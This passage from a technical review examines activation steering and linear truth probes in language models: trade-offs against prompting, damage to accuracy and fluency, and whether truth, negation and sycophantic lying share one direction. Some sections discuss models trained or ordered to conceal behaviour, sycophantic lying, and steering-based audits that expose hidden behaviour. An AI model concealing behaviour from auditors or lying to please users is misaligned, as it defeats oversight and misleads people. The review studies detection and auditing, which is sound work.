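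In steering's favor, *AntiPaSTO* reports a steering score 6.9 times that of prompting on everyday moral dilemmas, though it used Gemma-3-1B, a model small enough that it may follow instructions poorly. In the newsletter post *Caught and Corrected*, Glover tested models that had been explicitly ordered to conceal a problem. Steering produced honest replies in 77–99% of cases, while adding "answer honestly" to the prompt produced them in 1–11%. The test was small and informal, and the honesty prompt was only one line, but the result makes sense. The added instruction conflicts with the order to conceal, whereas a steering vector acts on the activations regardless of the prompt.

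### Evasion, repetition and lost knowledge

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) measured three effects of steering on the same models. ActAdd adds a fixed vector, while ODESteer is adaptive.

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 50.6% | 96.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ActAdd | 67.9% | 86.8% | 35.3% |
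| Gemma-2-2B, ODESteer | 66.2% | 95.9% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 47.4% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, ITI | 59.1% | 90.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, ActAdd | 65.3% | 90.8% | 46.6% |

ActAdd made both models more truthful on TruthfulQA but less informative, and it lowered their MMLU scores by about 17 and 18 points. Gemma's informativeness fell by 9 points, and the model missed at least 32% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly before steering.

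On Gemma, ODESteer gained nearly as much truthfulness without either loss. However, Dalili and colleagues found that ODESteer more than halved a Llama model's score on school maths, so a multiple-choice exam can miss damage to longer answers.

Some evasive answers are improvements. Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B for a fact that it hadn't believed at first but was now sure of. Without steering, the model said it hadn't believed the Earth was round until high school. With steering, it replied "I have no comment". That reply is appropriate because the model never went to high school, but it would be useless as an answer to a factual question.

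Damage to fluency can build up over a conversation. When Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards compassion with a fixed vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. With the mirror rule, the share stayed stable. When they steered towards honesty, it stayed below 5% with every method.

Steering can also reduce accuracy in unexpected ways. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests, and accuracy fell in every MMLU category. The model had become much more likely to choose option C, though it had not refused any of the questions.

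Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out models that companies offer only through an interface. Developers must search for the best layer to steer in each new model. For honesty, it was layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. Steering has little effect on running time, since all the methods that Herbster and colleagues timed were within about 1% of the unsteered model's speed.

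### When a style edit damages truthfulness

An edit that isn't meant to affect truthfulness can still reduce it if the edit's direction overlaps with the truthfulness direction. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to write like Shakespeare or the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They found that some attention heads respond to both style and truth, and the style and truthfulness directions overlap more in these heads than in others.

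Suppose the style direction in one head is (1, 0) and the truthfulness direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 units of style moves the activation by 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 along the truthfulness direction. Adding the truthfulness direction to compensate would undo some of the style change. StyliTruth therefore removes the part of the truthfulness direction that lies along the style direction, which leaves (0, 0.8). Moving the activation 1.5 units that way adds 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 along the original truthfulness direction, which cancels the loss without changing the style.

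The next table shows the share of answers that were both truthful and informative on a Chinese translation of TruthfulQA, in the style of the novel. The first row uses a subspace with no dimensions, which is the same as no edit.

| Edit | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| None | 68.1% |
| Mean-difference vector for style | 29.2% |
| StyliTruth without separating the directions | 31.9% |
| StyliTruth with a constant strength | 20.2% |
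| StyliTruth | 50.0% |

Separating the directions recovered 18 points, but the styled model was still 18 points below the unedited one. Some of that gap may come from the judge, which had to grade answers in an archaic style. Varying the strength between tokens mattered more than separating the directions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The Gemini results show why the baseline matters. If the DeepMind team had compared the updated model only with the unsteered one, they could have reported a gain of almost 18 points without mentioning that prompting gained 20. A fair test gives each method the same labelled questions and similar effort. The prompt should include a carefully written instruction as well as examples, and fine-tuning should use a small adapter.

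Researchers have to choose the steering strength and layer on questions left out of the final score. Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen both on their own test scenarios, so MASK is the better test of their method. Researchers should also compare methods at a similar loss of capability, since a stronger edit can nearly always produce more of the target behaviour.

A comparison also needs the same judge for every method, since papers use different ones. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano as its judge. People should also grade a sample of answers without knowing which method produced them, as the DeepMind team did. It also helps to check the judge against measures that don't rely on it, such as the similarity between steered replies and honest ones, as Herbster and colleagues did.

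Small test sets also make methods hard to compare. Turner and Kurzeja had 256 validation questions and found that they needed improvements of at least 10% to tell a real effect from noise. With 1,000 questions, if two methods differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1/1000), or about 1 percentage point. Reporting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, would also show harm that isn't visible in an average.

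### When steering is still a sensible choice

Someone who wants fewer factual errors from a capable model should try a better prompt first, then a small adapter if labelled data are available. Steering is worth testing when processing a long prompt with every request would take too much compute, or as an addition to a prompt. Combining the two may help little, since adding ITI to a few-shot prompt raised True\*Info by only 1.9 points.

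Steering is most useful for auditing a model that may be hiding something. AuditBench contains models trained to conceal a particular behaviour. An AI investigator discovered the behaviour in 42–44% of cases without steering and in 83–91% with the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues. Auditors often have the weights needed for steering, and they can accept clumsy text or lost knowledge because no user depends on the answers.

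*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports about 90% confidence that the method works very well for audits, but only about 40% confidence that it could run all the time without calibration for each deployment.

A steered model can also help check an unsteered one. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) uses steering to write a more honest alternative to a model's reply, so that a judge model can compare the two and detect subtle manipulation. About a quarter of the steered replies contained phrases such as "I am an AI", which would annoy users but matters less when the reply is used only for comparison.

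## Is there one direction for every kind of truth?

ITI and TruthX learn their directions from a single benchmark of common misconceptions. These directions can work more widely only if other kinds of truth lie along similar ones, and researchers disagree about whether that is the case. Some find a different direction for each task, while others find a shared one that appears only when the training data are varied. The evidence best fits a mixture, in which some directions work for many kinds of truth, others work for only one, and a probe trained on one dataset picks up both.

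### Evidence for separate directions

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write answers for ten datasets covering trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They placed the probe on the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 when placed on the last token.

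Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most probes did better than chance, but the scoring treated an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, so a probe that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones also counted as a success. A simple measure of confidence, the lowest score that the model gave to any token of its answer, usually did at least as well as a probe trained on another dataset. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models encode several "skill-specific" kinds of truth. The comparison with confidence doesn't fully support this, because a shared truth signal could also raise the model's confidence in right answers, and the probe and the confidence measure would then perform about equally well.

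In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' answers to questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and compared the probes' directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's datasets.

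The same researchers trained sparse probes, which use as few entries of the activation as possible, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their entries. They also found that a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the other six probes also did worse, as did a more complex classifier with 16 small networks.

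This last test is the strongest of the three. "Orthogonal" means a cosine of 0, and a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's activations, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so even a cosine of 0.3 would show much more overlap than chance. The sparse probes are also hard to interpret. If two entries carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe may keep either one, so two probes can use different entries to detect the same thing.

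Mean-difference vectors, the kind most often used for steering, overlap even less. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.12 between the vectors for TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors for school science questions (ARC-Challenge), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

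Lee and colleagues also ran a small test of an assumption behind ITI and TruthX, that truth in supplied answers resembles truth in a model's own answers. They computed one vector from prewritten TruthfulQA answers and another from answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. The cosine between the two was −0.10. When they used the first vector to classify the model's own answers, its AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. This pilot, with one model and 817 answers, is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the two directions can differ even on the same benchmark.

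### Evidence for a shared direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that earlier probes had failed to transfer because their training data were too narrow. They collected 49 datasets and kept eight for testing. The test datasets covered short-question answering, summarising, and completing a story or sentence, while the other 41 came from 14 other tasks. The table shows their probes' average accuracy on the eight test datasets in Llama-2-7B-chat. Guessing would give 50%.

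| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The 41, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The first row suggests that methods that learn only from TruthfulQA generalize poorly. The logistic probe was right 82.3% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but barely beat chance elsewhere. This matches the small gains that ITI and TruthX made on other benchmarks.

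With 41 training datasets, the probes were right about 70% of the time on tasks they weren't trained on, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly whether an answer was correct. Accuracy tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added more tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so variety mattered much more than quantity. For the mean-difference probe, training on the test dataset itself added only about one point, which suggests that the probe was already close to the best accuracy a mean difference can reach.

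GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. This probably doesn't explain the result on Story Cloze, which supplies its own wrong endings. There, the mean-difference probe trained on other tasks reached 73.1%, compared with 65.7% for asking the model. The "hyperplane" is defined over the joined outputs of many attention heads rather than a single activation, so steering with it would mean editing all of those outputs.

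Liu et al. and Azizian et al. both tested probes on tasks left out of training but reached opposite conclusions. One likely reason is that Liu et al. trained on 41 datasets and Azizian et al. on six. Another is that Liu et al. used mostly prewritten answers, while Azizian et al. used answers that the models wrote themselves. The results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. An accuracy of 70% is well above chance but about nine points below what logistic regression achieves with training data from the test dataset.

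### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built datasets to separate kinds of truth that earlier work had mixed. They cover five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
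- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them true, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Some false versions add "not", some change a number and others use a wrong name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation. The ethical examples come from an existing dataset.

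Two further datasets test lying. In sycophantic lying, a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To test for this, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again after a short biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same expert favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5% of cases.

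The other dataset puts true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying. The user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

Each dataset had its own logistic regression probe, trained on the activations at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others. For example, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But on both kinds of lying, probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Of the probes trained on lying, the sycophancy probe had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about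 0.28 on the five types, well below chance.

The researchers then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did well on each, about as well as the best separate probes. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists even though most of the separate probes miss it.

It is less clear what this general direction represents. In the expectation-inverted dataset, true statements have the label "lie", so a probe that perfectly followed literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 there. The joint probe does well on that dataset too, so it can't be following literal truth alone. The direction may represent something closer to whether a statement fits what the speaker is supposed to say. That would be the wrong target for reducing hallucinations, because a model should still give the fact to a user who expects a superstition.

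### Why transfer and joint training can both mislead

A small example shows how a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, and statements come from two domains, A and B. In both domains, the first number's averages for true and false statements are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. In A, the second number's averages are 6 apart, again with a standard deviation of 1. In B, the second number is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 5.

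Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores form bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best probe for A has weights of (1, 3), because the second number is more informative there. In A, s is 6.3 and the AUROC is almost 1. In B, the average scores are only 2 apart and the standard deviation is √(1 + 9 × 25) = 15, so s is 0.13 and the AUROC is 0.54.

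But the first number alone has an AUROC of 0.92 in both domains. A probe trained only on A also uses the second number, since it is useful there. A probe trained on both domains gives the second number about a tenth of the weight of the first, because it is mostly noise in B. This joint probe has an AUROC of about 0.97 in A and 0.90 in B.

Joint training can succeed even if the model has no shared truth signal. Suppose instead that the first number tracks truth only in A, the second tracks it only in B, and each is constant in the other domain. The weights (1, 1) then work perfectly in both domains, but the probe is only adding two unrelated signals. Azizian and colleagues saw something similar. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, but so did the sum of those seven probes.

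Testing on a third domain, left out of training, would distinguish a general direction from a sum of separate signals, because only the general direction should work there. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain, so its success fits both explanations. Liu and colleagues left whole tasks out of training, so their 70% is better evidence for a shared signal, even though it is a much lower figure.

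### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for both kinds of direction with repeated projection. They train a probe on all domains, scale its direction v to length 1, and remove that direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The new activations have no component along v, so a second probe has to use a direction at right angles to v. Repeating these steps gives a series of general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about concealed insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains.

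The researchers then removed directions that only some of the domains share. In total, they removed five directions for all domains, three for the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements, and six for the same group without the logical ones. They then trained probes separately on what remained of each domain, and these were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. So there are also directions that work for only one kind of truth, although ordinary training would mix them with more general ones.

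A related experiment found directions between the two extremes. The researchers erased all linear information about one type of truth, then retrained the probes for the others. Each new probe worked on its own type and some others but failed on the rest, and the types it failed on depended on which type the researchers had erased. Ying and colleagues call the whole pattern a spectrum of truthfulness.

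These methods show that such directions can be read from the activations, but they don't show that the model uses them. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may just be combinations of specific ones. Part of their evidence is that steering along a general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers.

### A better measure of similarity between probes

Two probes can give nearly the same scores even when their ordinary cosine similarity is near zero or negative. Cosine similarity counts every entry of the activation equally, though some entries vary a lot between examples and others hardly vary. A probe's weights on the entries that hardly vary have little effect on its scores, but they can dominate the cosine, and noise in the training data can push them in either direction. In the datasets of Ying and colleagues, the activations effectively vary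 along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. In general, it equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data.

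Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8,

which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. The Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (√109 × √109) = 91/109 = 0.83.

The probes use the second number differently, but the first varies ten times as much and determines most of each score, so they would rank most examples in a similar order.

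Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset. For each pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the two probes with how well the first probe worked on the second dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the test on 24 datasets in a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. The table shows R² for each measure.

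| Model and data | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, other language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The relation holds for gender classification as well as truth, so it is a general fact about linear probes. The follow-up proves why. If the test data have equally many true and false items and a good probe can separate them almost completely, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to

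s / √(4 + s²),

where s is the same measure of separation as before. AUROC also depends only on s. Both curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

This also makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a second probe trained on labelled data from the target dataset, and anyone with those labels could measure transfer directly. The cosine describes transfer well, but it can't predict how a probe will do on a kind of truth that has no labelled data.

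### What remains of the orthogonality claim

A low ordinary cosine between two probes is weak evidence that a model represents each kind of truth separately. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer, so it explained about 35% of the variation. Some of the apparent separation between their probes may come from weights that hardly affect the scores. Training two probes on different halves of the same dataset would help check this. If their ordinary cosine is also low, then a low cosine between probes from different datasets is little evidence that the model represents truth differently in each.

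Azizian and colleagues measured the failures of transfer directly, so those failures don't depend on how we compare directions. Making a probe safer on an unfamiliar task can also make it reject more right answers. When the researchers applied a probe to a task left out of training, it accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers. A stricter way of setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

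Mahalanobis similarity also depends on the data. If the two numbers in the worked example had equal variances on another dataset, the same two probes would have a cosine of −0.8 there and would mostly disagree. So two probes can be interchangeable on one kind of question and conflict on another.

The correction also doesn't settle the question for mean-difference vectors, since R² fell to 0.79 in the follow-up when the reference direction was a mean difference. The low cosines that Armstrong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues reported need a separate explanation. Noise may be part of it, because Armstrong and colleagues computed each vector from at most 50 questions, and from only 10 to 30 for some MMLU subjects.

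Their own transfer results show that these cosines are a poor guide to whether a vector works in another subject. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the science and biology vectors was below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science vector raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20.4 points over choosing by the model's own probabilities, while the biology vector gave no improvement. The science vector also raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 points. A small cosine can be enough because s depends on the spread of the scores as well as the distance between the averages. If the scores vary little along a vector, even a small gap between true and false answers is easy to detect.

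Results differed on TruthfulQA, where the science vector raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models and a vector computed from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the TruthfulQA vector as a direction for suitably cautious answers. It could also reflect the negations and hedges that mark true answers on that benchmark, which a vector computed from science questions would not capture.

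The low cosines between mean-difference vectors may matter more for steering than for detection. A slight overlap can be enough for a probe, but steering adds the whole vector. If one task's vector has a cosine of 0.12 with another's, its perpendicular component is more than 99% as long as the whole vector, and that movement isn't part of the second task's direction. This may be one reason a fixed edit learned on TruthfulQA can disturb other kinds of text.

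### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ying and colleagues found that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. They trained probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probe directions also became less similar.

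A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models did too, but only when the researchers trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Even the AUROC of 0.74 in the base models is too low for reliable detection.

Chat models are more sycophantic than base models, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why. If a chat model represents agreeing with a user very differently from stating a falsehood, whatever reduces falsehoods may not reduce sycophancy. The evidence so far is a correlation, and a stronger test would bring the two directions closer together during training and check whether the model becomes less sycophantic.

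These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a TruthX editor trained on a base model also works on its chat version. Post-training can leave the direction for ordinary facts mostly in place while moving the direction for sycophancy away from it. A vector learned from factual statements may then do little to stop a chat model from repeating a user's mistake, even though that answer is as false as a hallucination.

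### An argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which says that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. English can describe a language model, a probe and the probe's scores, so it can also express this sentence:

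"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

No probe can correctly judge the sentence "The probe will output FALSE for this sentence". If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false. The same argument applies to any probe, whether it uses one direction, many directions or a large neural network, and to a human fact-checker judging the sentence "The fact-checker will mark this sentence as false". The paper's title mentions only directions, but the limit applies to every method of judging truth.

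Allowing scores between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the problem. The ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", can consistently score 0.5, because its score x should equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

A third category fails in a similar way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that sorts statements into true, false and neither. "Neither" is a sensible label for the ordinary liar sentence, but it fails for "The classifier does not label this sentence true". If the classifier answers "neither", that sentence is true, so the label is wrong too. The paper's tests on 16 open models are more relevant to ordinary statements. Common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and in some settings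 they did worse than asking the model.

Jansma also tried the argument on a probe of Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It also gave accurate scores to some sentences about themselves, including "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical ones varied widely. Jansma presents this as a toy example. The varied scores don't strengthen the proof, because any score for a paradoxical sentence would be wrong. They may just reflect that such sentences are unlike the training data.

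The theorem guarantees at least one error, but it doesn't limit accuracy on sentences that don't mention the probe. A probe could classify every statement about medicine, history and broken mirrors correctly and still fail on the sentence about its own score. Jansma accepts this, and notes that similar theorems have not seriously held back mathematics. The argument also doesn't show whether there is one direction or many, because it would apply equally in both cases. Experiments are needed to find out how far a direction learned from one kind of truth extends to another.

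## Which changes of wording, prompt and difficulty defeat a probe?

A probe can fail when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. A probe that separates true from false almost perfectly on plain statements about cities may label true statements false and false ones true when they contain "not", and may do little better than guessing when the statements require counting.

A probe may fail on changed sentences for two reasons. The activations may no longer encode whether a sentence is true in a form that a simple probe can read, or they may still encode it, but the probe responds to something else that correlated with truth in its training data. Training a second probe on the changed sentences helps to distinguish these cases. If the second probe works, the information is present and the first probe had learned the correlated feature instead.

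### Negation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes on LLaMA-30B. The probes were small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. They were trained on simple statements, compiled by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Few of these statements contained a negation. The test used statements about science, a topic left out of training, and negated some of them. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

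| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

An accuracy of 37% means that the probe mostly ignored the "not", giving 63% of the negated sentences the label that would be correct without it.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy rose to only 53–60%, and they concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could get most of them wrong and still fit the data well. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences would have been a fairer test.

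Contrast-Consistent Search, which learns from pairs of opposite statements without labels, did no better, with an accuracy of 50–57%. In the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation is supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from separating the two groups cleanly. But the reported probes had a hidden layer, so they could use other differences between the groups.

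Levinstein and Herrmann list further properties that a probe could learn instead of truth, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". These give the same labels as truth on simple facts, but not on TruthfulQA, where the common belief is often the false answer.

### A truth axis and a polarity axis

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions instead of one. Along the truth axis, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a "not". Along the polarity axis, t_P, true and false swap sides when the statement is negated. An activation is then roughly

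h ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose the two axes are at right angles, and the polarity axis has twice the effect of the truth axis. Four statements about Paris then have these positions:

| Statement | Truth axis | Polarity axis |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 |
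| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 |

The mean difference between the two plain statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). A probe with weights (1, 2) gives "Paris is in France" a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and "Paris is in Australia" a score of −5, so it gets both right. But it gives "Paris is not in Australia" a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 3, so it gets both wrong. If we compute the mean difference from all four statements, the second coordinate cancels, leaving (2, 0). A probe along this direction classifies all four correctly.

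The name "polarity axis" is slightly misleading, because a sentence's value on the axis doesn't depend on whether it contains "not". In the table, the value is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Australia. One plausible reading is that it reflects whether the city and the country belong together, before the model accounts for any "not".

On this account, the model contains the information, but a probe trained only on plain statements mixes two signals because they always agree in those statements. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several models. They also tested a linear classifier on lies that a model produced in 52 realistic scenarios, and the classifier was right 93.8% of the time. Balancing the training data for negation removes only one confusion, though, and the remaining direction could still reverse under some other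 change, such as a change of language.

### From reversal to recovery across layers

Whether a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements, one at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

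The two axes account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity axis explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the truth axis about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the truth axis explained more, and the polarity axis's share was falling.

If the two axes have equal effects, as at layer 12, the plain statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe then gives both negated statements a score of 0, which doesn't separate the true one from the false one. If the truth axis has twice the effect of the polarity axis, the plain-statement probe has weights of (2, 1). "Paris is not in Australia" then lies at (2, −1) and scores 4 − 1 = 3, which is correct. This second case roughly matches layer 7, since an axis with twice the effect has four times the variance.

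Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the computation rather than the model's final way of representing truth. Their probes support this, because the direction for statements about one or two facts changes sharply in the middle layers and then stays much the same. Both findings can be right, since many models may pass through the same stage.

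In the early layers, then, the probe had learned something other than truth, and the model may not yet have combined the fact with the "not". That can't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which were trained on plain statements, failed on negated ones even in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. Their study used an older model, more varied sentences and non-linear probes, and any of these could have contributed.

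### Asking "Is the following correct?"

Most studies of truth directions give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. For statements about one or two facts, the directions with and without this prompt were almost orthogonal. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions became more similar in the last layers. Rewording the request for a judgment barely changed the direction.

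As with probes for different tasks, a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two probes classify statements differently, so the transfer tests are better evidence. When probes trained on bare statements were tested on prompted ones, accuracy fell sharply at every layer for counting, but only at certain layers for single facts. For arithmetic, it fell less severely.

The shift depends on the "Answer:" cue. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the cue, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. The cue probably matters because it changes what the model has to predict. Any sentence can follow a bare statement, but after "Answer" the model has to predict a verdict, and the probe reads the activation at that point.

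The question does matter when it comes with the "Answer:" cue. When the researchers replaced the question with a meaningless phrase, "Green table running bright", and kept the cue, the direction still moved away from the one for bare statements, but by less than with a real question. Only prompts that asked for a judgment improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without a prompt, but its average AUROC was 0.96 with a prompt. The pattern differed in the two Gemma models, where the counting probes improved most on simple facts.

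A new probe trained on prompted statements works well for simple facts, so the model still has the information. The old probe had learned a direction specific to one format. This is a problem for steering, because a model answering a user is in a different situation from one that has just read a bare statement.

### Premises that come before the statement

A truth probe should respond to earlier text only if that text bears on the statement being judged. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt gives premises, such as that December falls in New York's winter, and states that they are correct. The last sentence then states that a particular answer is correct or incorrect, and the probe judges that sentence.

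To measure relevance, they compared how far different premises moved the probe's score:

error = |score with an irrelevant premise − score without one| / |score with the relevant premise − score without one|.

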